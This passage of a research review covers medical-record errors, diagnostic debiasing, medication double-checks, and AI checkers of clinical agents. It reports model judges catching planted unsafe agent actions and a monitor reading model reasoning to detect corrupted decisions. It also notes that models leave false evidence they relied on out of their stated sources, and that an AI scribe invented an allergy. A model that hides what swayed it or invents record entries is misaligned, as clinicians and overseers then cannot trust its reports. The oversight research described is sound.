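|---|---|---|
| Past pulmonary embolism | The letters "PE" in a note nearly ten years old, with later entries copied from it | Asking the patient, or an old scan |
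| "Moves all extremities" in the paralysed man's notes | Text that software filled in from an earlier examination | Examining his legs |
| Plan to give heparin | A doctor's intention on the day of admission, copied for five days | The log of drugs given |
| Penicillin allergy | A rash in childhood, with no test since | A dose under observation |
| Aspirin allergy invented by an AI scribe | A program's transcript of one consultation | The recording, or asking the patient |

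In all five cases, the label would have given a careful reader reason to doubt the entry but not enough information to correct it. It would also have shown which entries were copies and therefore added almost no evidence.

NIST's worry about overwhelming the reader applies less to a model than to a doctor, because a model can take in the history of every entry at once. A hospital could therefore supply that history to the model by default and to clinicians on request. However, models do overlook entries in long records, and adding several lines of history to each entry would make a record much longer. It may be better to supply the history only for entries that bear on the current decision.

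Text written by a model is harder to trace than pasted text. Epic can recognise a pasted sentence because its characters are unchanged, but a model that summarises ten notes produces new wording. The software must record which notes the model reads as it reads them, because nobody can reliably work this out later. Asking the model to list its sources is a poor substitute. About half the time, GPT-5.4's answers left out the false evidence it had read, and its list of sources could have the same gaps.

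We don't yet know whether models would use such labels well. The experiments varied who had made a claim, but none told a model which entries were copies. A fair test would give models the same records with no labels, with labels showing only the author's role, and with labels showing the original observation. It would have to include true entries as well as false ones, because otherwise a label that made a model doubt everything would look like a success.

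### When an agent finds a doubtful allergy

Suppose an AI agent is preparing a patient's record for an operation. The allergy list includes penicillin but doesn't describe the reaction. Two years after that entry, another doctor prescribed amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the record mentions no ill effects. The agent could flag the conflict, ask someone about it, or amend the list.

A prescription with no recorded reaction is only weak evidence that an allergy label is wrong. Suppose that, before seeing the prescription, the agent had put the chance that the label was right at 5%. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 30% of patients never take a drug prescribed despite an allergy label, perhaps because a pharmacist notices the allergy, and that half of the allergic patients who do take it have a reaction that never reaches this record. Then 65% of allergic patients would have a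 prescription with no recorded reaction (30% plus half of the remaining 70%), as would nearly all patients who are not allergic. The chance of a true allergy would fall only from 5% to about 3.3%.

If the patient confirms having finished the course without a reaction, the evidence against an allergy is much stronger. If one allergic patient in ten could truthfully say this, the chance of an allergy falls to about 0.5%. So the agent learns far more by asking this one question than by any amount of further reasoning about the prescription. If the patient took the drug in hospital, the agent can get part of the answer from the log of medicines given, which shows that a nurse gave the dose.

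An agent that deleted the label based only on the prescription would be right about 29 times in 30. That is still too risky, because across 10,000 such patients it would delete the labels of about 330 who are truly allergic. The PALACE trial enrolled patients at about the same risk, but a clinician watched them take the drug and could treat a reaction. If an agent deleted the label without telling anyone, an anaesthetist might give the first dose during an operation, with no reason to expect a reaction.

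The agent should therefore flag the conflict and query it, and leave the amendment to a person. In practice, this could work as follows:

1. The agent looks for the original reaction, its date and the drug involved, and for evidence that the patient took the later prescription. It changes nothing.
2. Until someone resolves the conflict, it treats the allergy as real. If the patient needs an antibiotic urgently, it tells the prescriber about both entries at once and leaves the choice to the prescriber.
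3. It asks the patient, or asks a nurse to do so, in neutral terms: "Have you taken amoxicillin or any other penicillin since then, and what happened?" A question such as "You're not really allergic, are you?" invites agreement.
4. It drafts a correction and sends it to a clinician with the authority to change the allergy list, who may decide that the patient should have an observed dose first.
5. After approval, it records the new entry with the evidence, the date and the approver's name. It keeps the old entry visible as superseded, so that staff can recognise the same label if it arrives again from another hospital.

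The approver should see the original entries and the patient's own answer as well as the agent's summary. Otherwise the approver would depend on the AI as much as Doctronic's reviewers did. The doctor who prescribed the amoxicillin is not an ideal approver, because that doctor may have missed the allergy and might prefer to believe it was never real.

If the agent flags a conflict by writing "penicillin allergy doubtful" in a progress note, doctors may copy the sentence for years, and another model may include it in a summary without the reasons. It would be better to put the flag in a task list, where it stays attached to the two conflicting entries and disappears when a clinician has dealt with it.

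The same limits should apply when an agent adds an allergy, even though adding one seems cautious. If a patient reports a swollen throat after a new drug, the agent should warn the prescriber immediately. But an unconfirmed allergy can do harm if it becomes permanent, as penicillin labels show. The agent could enter the allergy as provisional, with the patient's own words and the date, and ask a clinician to confirm or remove it before the patient goes home.

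## Does it help to form a judgement before reading earlier opinions?

A diagnosis can carry a label showing that its evidence is weak, but readers see the label and the diagnosis together. Another safeguard is to have a doctor or a model form a judgement from the findings before learning what others concluded. Trials with doctors give this idea only modest support. It may suit AI systems better, because software can hide earlier opinions from a model completely and reveal them later.

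### What hospitals have tried

A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause in which the doctor asks whether the working diagnosis still fits. It needs a trigger, since doctors who feel sure see no reason to pause. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults*, a 2026 review, recommends tying the pause to an event. For example, if a patient does not improve on asthma treatment as expected, the doctor should ask whether the patient has asthma before adding another drug.

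Some checklists list diseases that could cause the patient's symptoms, while doctors use others to check their own thinking. In structured reflection, the doctor writes down the findings for and against the working diagnosis, then does the same for each alternative. The breathless woman's past panic attacks support a diagnosis of panic, but a pulse that stays fast after she calms down counts against it and fits a clot in her lungs. Cognitive forcing is a habit, learned in training, of recognising when a particular bias is likely and deliberately countering it, such as by looking for a second fracture after finding the first.

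Doctors use all of these after they have formed or read an opinion. A hospital could instead withhold the referral diagnosis until the doctor has assessed the patient, so that the diagnosis cannot influence the assessment.

### Structured reflection

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede and colleagues tested structured reflection with 36 residents in Rotterdam. The residents first evaluated six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled an earlier case but had a different diagnosis. Finally, they used structured reflection to diagnose those four again. Second-year residents' average score rose from 1.55 to 2.03 out of 4, and first-year residents' rose from 2.03 to 2.31.

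The researchers concluded that reflection tended to counter the bias from the earlier cases. But only the second-year residents had done worse on the lookalike cases than on the others (1.55 against 2.19). The first-year residents had done better on them (2.03 against 1.42), and reflection helped them too. Reflection may therefore improve diagnosis in general rather than remove a bias. No group looked at the cases again without reflecting, so some of the gain may also come from the second look itself.

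Other results are mixed. A review, *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016), found consistent benefits from guided reflection. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) tested a short and a long version on 186 students and found no effect on diagnostic accuracy. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, residents in general practice learned the method but diagnosed new cases no better one to three weeks later, when nobody prompted them to use it. A meta-analysis of 26 studies, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022), estimated that such tools can produce small improvements.

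There is little evidence from real wards. *Diagnostic Reboot* (Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues, 2021) tested a tool much like a time-out, which senior residents were supposed to use whenever a diagnosis was still uncertain after 24 hours. Only seven patients qualified while the tool was in use. Doctors ruled out the leading diagnosis in three of them, compared with 13 of 25 in the control period. These numbers are too small to show whether the tool helped.

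### Training doctors to notice bias

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave 145 Canadian medical students a 90-minute seminar with practice cases, while another 46 used the time for private study. The seminar covered two biases: ending the search after finding one problem, and choosing a common diagnosis because it comes to mind easily. More than three weeks later, both groups took a test with X-rays and heart tracings.

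| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a second problem when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Reported a second problem when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Recognised an uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Students in both groups were at least as likely to report a second problem that did not exist as to search for a real one. This suggests that they had trouble judging whether there was anything more to find, which a reminder to keep looking can't fix. The study was not randomized and could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more, so it does not rule out a small benefit.

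A randomized trial had a similar result. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave 76 participants, nearly all of them doctors, ten cases designed to mislead them. After each case, half of the participants had to answer the questions on a checklist called SLOW: whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. This group solved 2.8 cases on average, and the group without the checklist solved 3.1. In a case built to produce diagnostic momentum, 4 of 37 participants with the checklist and 3 of 37 without it were right.

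Doctors who tried the SLOW checklist in separate interviews liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful. A hospital that judged it by its users' opinions would have kept it. But the trial could have missed a modest effect, because about three quarters of the people recruited online dropped out or gave unusable answers.

### Why a warning does less than a second look

Doctors who get a general warning about bias learn that they may be wrong, but not where. Bias does the most damage when a doctor thinks the diagnosis is settled, and that is when the warning seems to apply to someone else. If she lists the findings, she has to account for a fast pulse whether or not she suspects herself of bias.

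Listing the findings works only if she knows that a persistently fast pulse counts against panic. This fits the view that missing knowledge causes many diagnostic errors, and may explain why the content of a checklist matters. In a direct comparison, a list of 25 possible diagnoses improved accuracy, while a list of questions about the user's own reasoning had no significant benefit. But in *Diagnostic Errors*, surgical trainees with checklists of diseases made no fewer mistakes than those without them.

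The best evidence on writing down an answer before seeing suggestions comes from *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, a study of British children's doctors. The doctors recorded the diagnoses they were considering and then saw a list from a program called Isabel. Their own lists omitted at least one clinically important diagnosis in 47 of 104 cases (45.2%). After they saw the program's list, the number fell to 34 (32.7%). In another five cases, the program suggested the missing diagnosis but the doctor ignored it. The suggestions helped, but no group saw the program's list first, so the study didn't test whether the order mattered.

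### What it costs to wait or to ignore

Forming a judgement first need not take long. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* reports that, in simulated cases with Isabel, users needed about six minutes to record their own decisions and one minute to revise them. Doctors have to do most of the work in those six minutes anyway. Full reflection on every patient would take longer, and two physicians quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) wrote that it "must be applied selectively to be practical".

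Ignoring earlier opinions could also reduce accuracy, because they are usually informative. The interns in the Dutch referral-letter experiment scored lowest when the family doctor made no suggestion, though the differences could have been due to chance. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, models gained 20.4 points on average from an expert's list and lost 5.4 from a misleading one. If every list were one of these two types, an average model would gain from seeing them as long as more than about 21% came from experts (20.4 × 0.21 is roughly 5.4 × 0.79). Some of the expert gain was copying, but the estimate still supports delaying an earlier opinion rather than discarding it.

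### Telling a model that the clinician is unsure

Lopez and colleagues also looked for ways to keep the gain and avoid the loss, using GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one version, the clinician's list began with an admission that the clinician was not confident in it. In another, the system's instructions described the clinician as inexperienced. A third combined the two.

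Without a remedy, the misleading list lowered the share of answers containing the right diagnosis by 10.4 percentage points for GPT-5, 3.2 for Claude and 2.9 for Gemini. The admission of doubt removed the loss in all three models. Claude then did slightly better with the misleading list (73.0%) than with no list (70.5%). The expert list still helped when the same admission preceded it.

This makes sense because the misleading list's main fault was an omission. A model that treats a list as incomplete can add diagnoses, which does no harm if the right one is already listed. The remedy did little to make GPT-5 or Gemini rank the right diagnosis first. The experiment also did not include a false fact about the patient that a model would have to reject, such as an embolism that never happened.

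The remedies also reduced the repetition of harmful next steps, though not reliably for the most dangerous ones. Averaged across the models and remedies, the share of moderately harmful steps that appeared in more than half of the answers fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. For potentially fatal steps, the share fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once without a remedy and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one.

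Lopez and colleagues suggest that hospitals ask clinicians to flag their doubts and pass them on to the model. But the Dutch residents were about as confident in their wrong diagnoses as in their right ones, so clinicians would often fail to flag the diagnoses that were wrong. The experiment better supports adding the caution every time. A standing instruction that any clinician's list may be incomplete would also be more honest than attributing doubt to a confident doctor, though a hospital would have to test its wording.

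### Keeping what most runs repeat

Another remedy relies on a model giving somewhat different answers each time. Lopez and colleagues kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the 20 answers to each case. This cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%. The filter kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps and removed 20.5%.

A doctor who normally asks only once would see a smaller improvement. Suppose a model repeats a dangerous step in 30% of its answers. Without the filter, the doctor has a 30% chance of seeing the step, and the filter would very probably remove it. If the model repeats the step in 80% of its answers, the filter will almost always keep it, so the doctor would be slightly worse off than with a single answer.

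The filter therefore removes suggestions that a model picks up only occasionally. It can't remove those that the clinician's list puts into most of the answers, because every run reads the same list. No potentially fatal step survived the filter in 10 of the 21 settings, but a third of such steps did in a Llama model, a slightly larger share than in GPT-4o.

### Separating the conversation from the diagnosis

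In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) turned 1,273 exam questions into conversations with a simulated patient who was convinced of a wrong diagnosis and stressed whatever supported it. One model questioned the patient for three rounds. Then either the same model or o1-mini, a model built for reasoning, read the conversation and chose the answer.

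| Model that questioned the patient | Correct when it also made the diagnosis | Correct when o1-mini made the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.0% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| o1-mini | 85.1% | – |

The gain probably came from using a stronger model for the diagnosis, rather than from separating the two jobs, as Zuo and colleagues conclude. In the last row, o1-mini did both jobs and did better than any of the divided pairs. Separation may even have hurt, since o1-mini then had to rely on a weaker model's questions. The diagnosing model also read the patient's theory and the first model's impressions in the transcript, so the study did not test what happens when that model cannot see an opinion.

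It did compare different instructions, and the results resemble those in doctors. Telling the models to look out for the patient's bias changed accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 points. Telling them to consider all the relevant medical aspects raised accuracy in all six models, by 2.5 to 5.5 points.

### Restating the patient's account

Hiding the original text from the model that answers seems to help more than telling it what to ignore. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026), a model retold 1,000 exam cases in a clinician's voice and in the voices of patients who talked about money troubles or about family and tradition. Twelve small open models answered 63.5% correctly in the clinical version and 54.6% and 53.1% in the two patient versions. In one case, a patient denied having hallucinations ("I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there"), but most of the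 models chose a form of dementia known for them.

Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking narrowed the accuracy gap between the clinical and patients' versions by only 14%, mainly because answers to the clinical version got worse. Singh and colleagues then had each model rewrite the account as a clinical case, without adding a diagnosis, and answer from the rewrite alone. In the 11 models that could do this, the gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points, and accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points. Part of the gain came because the rewriting procedure also made the exam question clearer.

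Rewriting introduced errors. Of the rewritten patient accounts, 34% gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, typically eight years off, and many contained an invented vital sign, test result or dose. If software saved such a rewrite in the record, the next reader could mistake the invented value for a measurement. The record should therefore keep the original account, and the model should use the rewrite only as a temporary aid. A fixed form narrowed the gap as much as prose did and left less room for invention, but it lost more facts and was 7.1 points less accurate.

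### A staged reading for an AI record reader

A hospital could combine these ideas as follows:

1. The software gives the model the patient's symptoms, vital signs, examination findings and test results. It holds back the problem list, the referral diagnosis and earlier assessments. It never holds back allergies from a model that recommends drugs.
2. The model writes a ranked list of possible diagnoses, with the findings for and against each and any tests it would want. The software saves the list so that nobody can alter it.
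3. In a new session that doesn't contain the first list, the model reads the same findings together with the earlier assessments, their dates and the evidence behind them. It then writes a second list.
4. The software compares the two lists and records which diagnoses moved. The model names the entry that it thinks explains each change.
5. The clinician sees both lists. If a single entry accounts for an important change, the clinician checks that entry before acting.

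For the 78-year-old with chest pain, the model's first list of diagnoses might have ranked pulmonary embolism low. It would probably have ranked it higher after reading "PE" on the problem list. Comparing the two rankings would have shown how much the case for a scan depended on that entry, though it couldn't have shown that the entry was false. The physician would then have had a reason to question the patient before ordering the scan.

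Researchers have tested parts of this design but not the whole. Lopez and colleagues measured a clinician's influence by comparing separate runs with and without the clinician's list, which is essentially how steps 2 to 4 would work. They recommend that users of easily swayed models get the model's own answer first, but did not test whether doctors do better that way. The Isabel study is the nearest test of the final step. For step 1, the rewriting experiment shows that withholding text can help, but it withheld a way of speaking rather than a diagnosis. The model's explanation in step 4 is the least reliable part, since GPT-5.4 often failed to mention statements that had changed its answer, but the software's comparison does not depend on that explanation.

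The new session in step 3 guards against a model's tendency to keep its first answer. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, had 32 models work through blood cancer cases in three rounds, requesting information and giving a diagnosis in each. Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully correct in the last round. This figure overstates that tendency, because the last round required a more exact diagnosis, and half of the first diagnoses that were correct also fell short by then. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial mistakes. But eight other models estimated risk less accurately when they could see their previous estimates, so starting a new session seems worth the small extra effort.

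A doctor who has read an earlier opinion can't erase it from memory before judging the case. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, residents read a Wikipedia article about a disease and diagnosed cases six hours later in what seemed to be an unrelated study. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about, compared with 0.70 on cases that resembled one they had not. Once a doctor has read a colleague's diagnosis, the hospital needs another doctor to find out what someone would have concluded without it. If a model has read the diagnosis, the software can run the case again with the diagnosis left out.

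Even then, the findings reflect earlier opinions. Heparin in the log shows that somebody was worried about clots. Missing results can mislead too. When triage nurses mentioned heart failure, doctors tested less often for embolism. A model that never saw the nurse's words would still lack the results of tests nobody ordered. So in step 2 the model should list the tests it would recommend, before it reads why earlier doctors decided against them.

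## Does a second checker catch the error?

A judgement made without seeing earlier opinions can still be wrong, so hospitals also have people check each other's work. The best-studied example is the double check of medicines, in which a nurse about to give a drug asks a colleague to confirm the drug and the dose. Similarly, developers now use one AI model to judge another's actions, and hospitals expect doctors to review a model's answers. In each case, the value of the second check depends largely on what the checker has seen.

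An independent check is done by someone who has not seen the first person's answer. For example, a second nurse reads the order, works out the dose and examines the syringe alone. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "Can you check this? It's 2 mg of morphine," so the second nurse knows what to expect before looking.

### What independence is worth

Suppose that each of two nurses misses 10% of wrong doses. If their misses are unrelated, the second nurse overlooks a tenth of the errors that got past the first, and only 1% get past both. If the second nurse misses exactly the same errors as the first, 10% get past both and the second check has achieved nothing. In general:

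share that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a research review by Koyama and colleagues, distinguishes errors that arise within one person from errors with an outside cause, such as illegible text. A colleague is unlikely to repeat a slip that a nurse made because of tiredness, but an error in the source can mislead them both.

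Most real checks fall between the two extremes. Suppose that of every 100 wrong doses, five match an order that is itself wrong, so comparing the dose with the order can't reveal the mistake. Each nurse also misses five of the other 95, for a total of ten. Two nurses checking independently would both miss the first five and, on average, about 0.26 of the other 95. A third nurse would bring the total closer to five, but adding nurses can't bring it below five while they all read the same order.

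A second check can do harm if each nurse relies on the other. If the first nurse becomes less careful and misses 15% of errors, and the second, who has heard the expected answer, overlooks 80% of those, 12% of errors get through, compared with 10% for one careful nurse working alone.

### Double-checking medicines

Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies of double-checking in hospitals and rated only three as good. Only two of those three compared error rates. In one, at a Finnish hospital, double-checked doses had less than half the odds of an error. The other was a simulation in which researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug for 43 pairs of nurses. Of those who had to double-check, 33% caught the wrong dose and all caught the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% of those who did not. But the nurses who had to double-check were giving insulin and the others a sedative, and nurses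 may be more careful with insulin whatever the rules require.

Some of the weaker studies had designs that favoured double-checking. In a trial of insulin injections, nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the other group's records for errors. Since people report fewer errors than a search finds, the double-check group would probably have looked safer even if the second check did nothing. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

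The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. It accepts that good studies are scarce but defends the selective use of independent checks. Its position is compatible with the review's, because few of the studies recorded whether the checks were independent.

Researchers at a children's hospital in Sydney recorded how 298 nurses checked medication while giving 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these, and its policy set out steps for nurses to check without telling each other what they expected to find. The nurses made an independent check of 36 doses (1.0%) and a primed check of 3,296 (92.5%). For the remaining 231, they made an incomplete check or none.

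The researchers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. They counted any departure from hospital policy or the manufacturer's instructions as an error, so these are not rates of dangerous mistakes. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the true figure could be anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. This suggests that primed checks do little, though a moderate benefit is still possible. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether those work. The checks took about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital.

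Double-checking looked more effective where it was optional. Nurses asked for a check on 416 of the 1,577 doses where it was optional, and those had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for the rest. A nurse who asks for a check may already suspect a particular problem, which gives the colleague something to look for. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful in other ways.

Independent checks seem to be rare for practical reasons. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or shortened checks because they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, worked in crowded medication rooms, had no free colleague or believed the check was unnecessary. They also point out that a signature for a second check does not show that the check was independent. A manager in Sydney who counted signatures could have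 concluded that more than 90% of the required checks had been done properly.

Even a nurse who takes part in a check may not recognise the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have stopped at the double check but that reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses went over the incorrect step together and accepted it. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check, and only 55% noticed a documented allergy.

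### Patients who read their own notes

Nurses who check a dose against an order don't test whether the order itself is right. Patients can sometimes catch a wrong order, because they know things about themselves that are missing from their records or recorded wrongly.

Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, surveyed patients of three American health systems that let them read their doctors' notes online. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had found a mistake, and 42.3% of those considered the worst mistake somewhat or very serious. This means about 9% of all the readers had found a mistake they considered at least somewhat serious, including about 2% who had found one they considered very serious. In a smaller survey, reported in *Patients'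 Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, a similar share (17.8% of 445 patients) had noticed errors.

These are shares of patients, not of notes. Among patients who had read four or more notes, 27% had found a mistake, compared with 10% of those who had read one. The figures may also be too high for patients in general, because only 22% of those invited replied, and people who had found a mistake had more reason to reply. Nobody checked whether the patients were right. But patients must also have missed some errors, because few would recognise a wrong laboratory value.

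The mistakes that patients called very serious were often the kind that mislead later readers. Of the 356 that Bell and colleagues could classify, 27.5% concerned diagnoses, 23.9% medical history, and 14.0% medicines or allergies, while 6.5% were notes about somebody else. One patient's notes recorded lung cancer. The entry was plausible, like the 78-year-old's embolism, but the patient had never had the disease, though a lung had collapsed in 1976.

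Among patients with a master's degree or doctorate, 25.6% had found a mistake in their notes, compared with 12.0% of those who had not studied beyond high school. The more educated patients are unlikely to have had twice as many errors, so they were probably more likely to notice them. A hospital that relied on patients to correct the record would therefore give less protection to people with less schooling, and none to those who never log in to read their notes.

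A mistake that a patient finds may still go uncorrected. In a Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record of Mental Health Care Patients*, about four in ten patients who had found an error or omission did nothing about it. Giving patients a simple way to respond may help. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* examined 1,655 comments that patients had attached to their records, and 590 (35.7%) concerned errors, missing information or disagreements. Patients commonly said what the entry should be, as in "It's the left foot, not the right as it says in the note." A surgeon who was shown that comment could act on it.

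### Models that judge an agent's actions

Few hospitals could afford a nurse to check every action of an AI agent, so developers often give the job to another model. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested how well this works in a simulated record system, where agents looked up laboratory results and placed orders. Ghafouri made 416 altered copies of 193 error-free runs, planting one mistake in each copy, such as a tenfold dose, an order for the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory test. Six open models then judged the originals and the copies separately.

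Ghafouri measured how much more often the judges flagged a faulty copy than its original, because a judge that flagged everything would catch every mistake. In the table, zero means a judge could not tell the two apart, and 100 would be a perfect score.

| What the judges could read | Difference in flags, final answer unchanged (points) | Difference in flags, final answer changed (points) | Correct runs flagged |
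|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| Also the data the record returned | 81 | 68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

The judges that read only the final answer were useless, and even a better model could not have caught many of the errors. If an agent skips a potassium test but places the same order as in the correct run, its final answer can be identical. Even when the mistake did change the answer, the judges could not recognise it, because a wrong potassium value looks much like a right one until someone compares it with the laboratory result.

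Data from the record helped judges most with misreported values, raising detection by 64 points. These errors were still the hardest to detect, and even with all the information, the judges flagged only 49% of them on average. Ghafouri read 40 explanations in which a judge had passed a run as safe. In nine of them, the judge had noted that a reported value contradicted the record but had not treated this as a reason to object.

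MedGemma, the only judge adapted for medicine, did worse overall than the general model of the same size. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

Using more judges also didn't help much. The best single judge scored 81 points when the groups of errors were combined, and all six together scored about 85. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, six should have done far better than one. Ghafouri attributes the small gain to overlap in the judges' mistakes, as we would expect if some errors are hard for all models of this kind to judge.

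A checker that works differently added more. Ghafouri wrote a program with fixed rules, such as one requiring an agent to look up the relevant laboratory result before placing an order. The program caught every skipped test but none of the 60 wrong codes, which stood for the wrong test, drug or referral. A majority of the judges caught all 60. Together, the program and the judges caught 97% of the planted errors. The errors they missed must all have been misreported values, about a dozen of the 60, because one or the other caught every error of the other seven kinds.

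The 97% probably overstates how well the program works. Ghafouri accepted a run as correct only if it had already passed the program's rules, so the program could not raise a false alarm on any of the originals. The planted errors were also of known kinds, and the tasks were short. But the rules did find nine faulty runs that nobody had altered, among the 587 that the test's standard scoring had accepted. In each of the nine, the agent had rightly placed no order but had never looked up the result that would justify this, so someone who read only the answers would have called the run correct.

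False alarms could be a problem for any such judge in daily use, because staff may stop reading warnings if most of them are false. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of an agent's actions were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would point to a real fault. If 5% were faulty, the figure would be 63%.

### Models that look for errors in notes

The judges in Ghafouri's test could compare an action with the record. An error in a note is harder to find when there is nothing to compare the note to. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes Using Language Models*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) gave models 925 notes, about half of which contained one planted error, and asked whether each note was correct. GPT-5 was right 66.9% of the time with the usual instructions, and 78.5% of the time after software had repeatedly rewritten the instructions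 to improve results on practice notes. Two doctors who had each read part of the same collection scored 79.6% and 71.6%.

With the usual instructions, GPT-5 scored 72.0% on notes adapted from exam questions but 57.6% on real hospital notes, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The rewritten instructions raised its score on the hospital notes to 72.9%.

Two checkers with the same overall accuracy can also fail in different ways. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the same notes. After receiving ten randomly chosen examples, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4.1 were both right about 71% of the time. But the paper's results for each type of error imply that GPT-5 caught about 96% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 55% of the correct notes, while GPT-4.1 caught 67% and wrongly flagged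 24%.

If one note in 20 contains an error, GPT-5 would catch 48 of the 50 errors in 1,000 notes and raise about 520 false alarms. GPT-4.1 would catch 34 and raise about 230. Giving GPT-4.1 examples chosen for their similarity to the note reduced its false alarms to 21% of correct notes, which would still be about 200. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a hospital should ask how many errors a checker catches and how many false alarms it raises before buying it.

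The planted errors conflicted with something else in the note or with general medical knowledge. One note, for example, gave a diagnosis that did not fit the examination findings. The false embolism in the 78-year-old's record conflicted with neither, so a checker that read only his latest note would have found no sign of an error.

In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) trained models to compare AI-written text with its source. Twelve physicians had graded 840 such texts. The models' average score for distinguishing safe from unsafe texts, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, rose from 66% to 83% with training. Such a checker could catch an allergy that a scribe had invented, if it had the transcript. It would pass a summary that repeated the false embolism, because the summary would match its source.

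Omissions are harder to catch than additions, since the checker has to notice something that isn't there. Ghafouri cites work by Fox and colleagues in which models detected added or altered content in AI-written notes but were close to chance at detecting what the notes left out.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Sometimes a checker can't see what misled the first model. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this with the exam questions to which they had added false statements. Their monitor, a small model called GPT-4.1-mini, received the case without the false statement, and either the first model's final response or its reasoning. It then estimated the probability that something other than the clinical evidence had steered the decision. The researchers set the warning threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the answers to questions with no false statement added.

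When the monitor read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, it caught 78% of the answers that had followed the false statement. When it read final responses instead, it caught at most 32% for any model. This fits the earlier finding that models often refer to a false statement in their reasoning but not in their responses.

The monitor caught 78% when it had guidance describing the signs of a corrupted decision, such as an answer that appears late in the reasoning without support from what came before. Without the guidance it caught 46%. Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the guidance after studying the same data, so the monitor would probably do worse on new cases. Even with access to the reasoning of R1-14B, a smaller model, the monitor caught only 18% without guidance and 41% with it.

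Reading an agent's reasoning did not help Ghafouri's judges overall, and it made them 18 points worse at detecting misreported values. The two results probably differ because the checkers had different information. Ghafouri's judges already had the data from the record, and the faulty reasoning sometimes repeated the false value, which may have made that value seem better supported. Linzmayer and Elhadad's monitor did not have the false statement, so it was most likely to find a trace of it in the reasoning. A checker should therefore get the evidence the first model used, and the reasoning matters most when that evidence is missing.

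Hospitals often can't get a commercial model's full reasoning, but they can keep a copy of everything the model read so that a checker can search it for the false statement.

### Doctors who check a model

Most plans for medical AI rely on a doctor to catch the model's mistakes. The main worry with this is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's output when their own judgement or other evidence should have made them reject it.

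*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. The other physicians received unaltered suggestions.

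| | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
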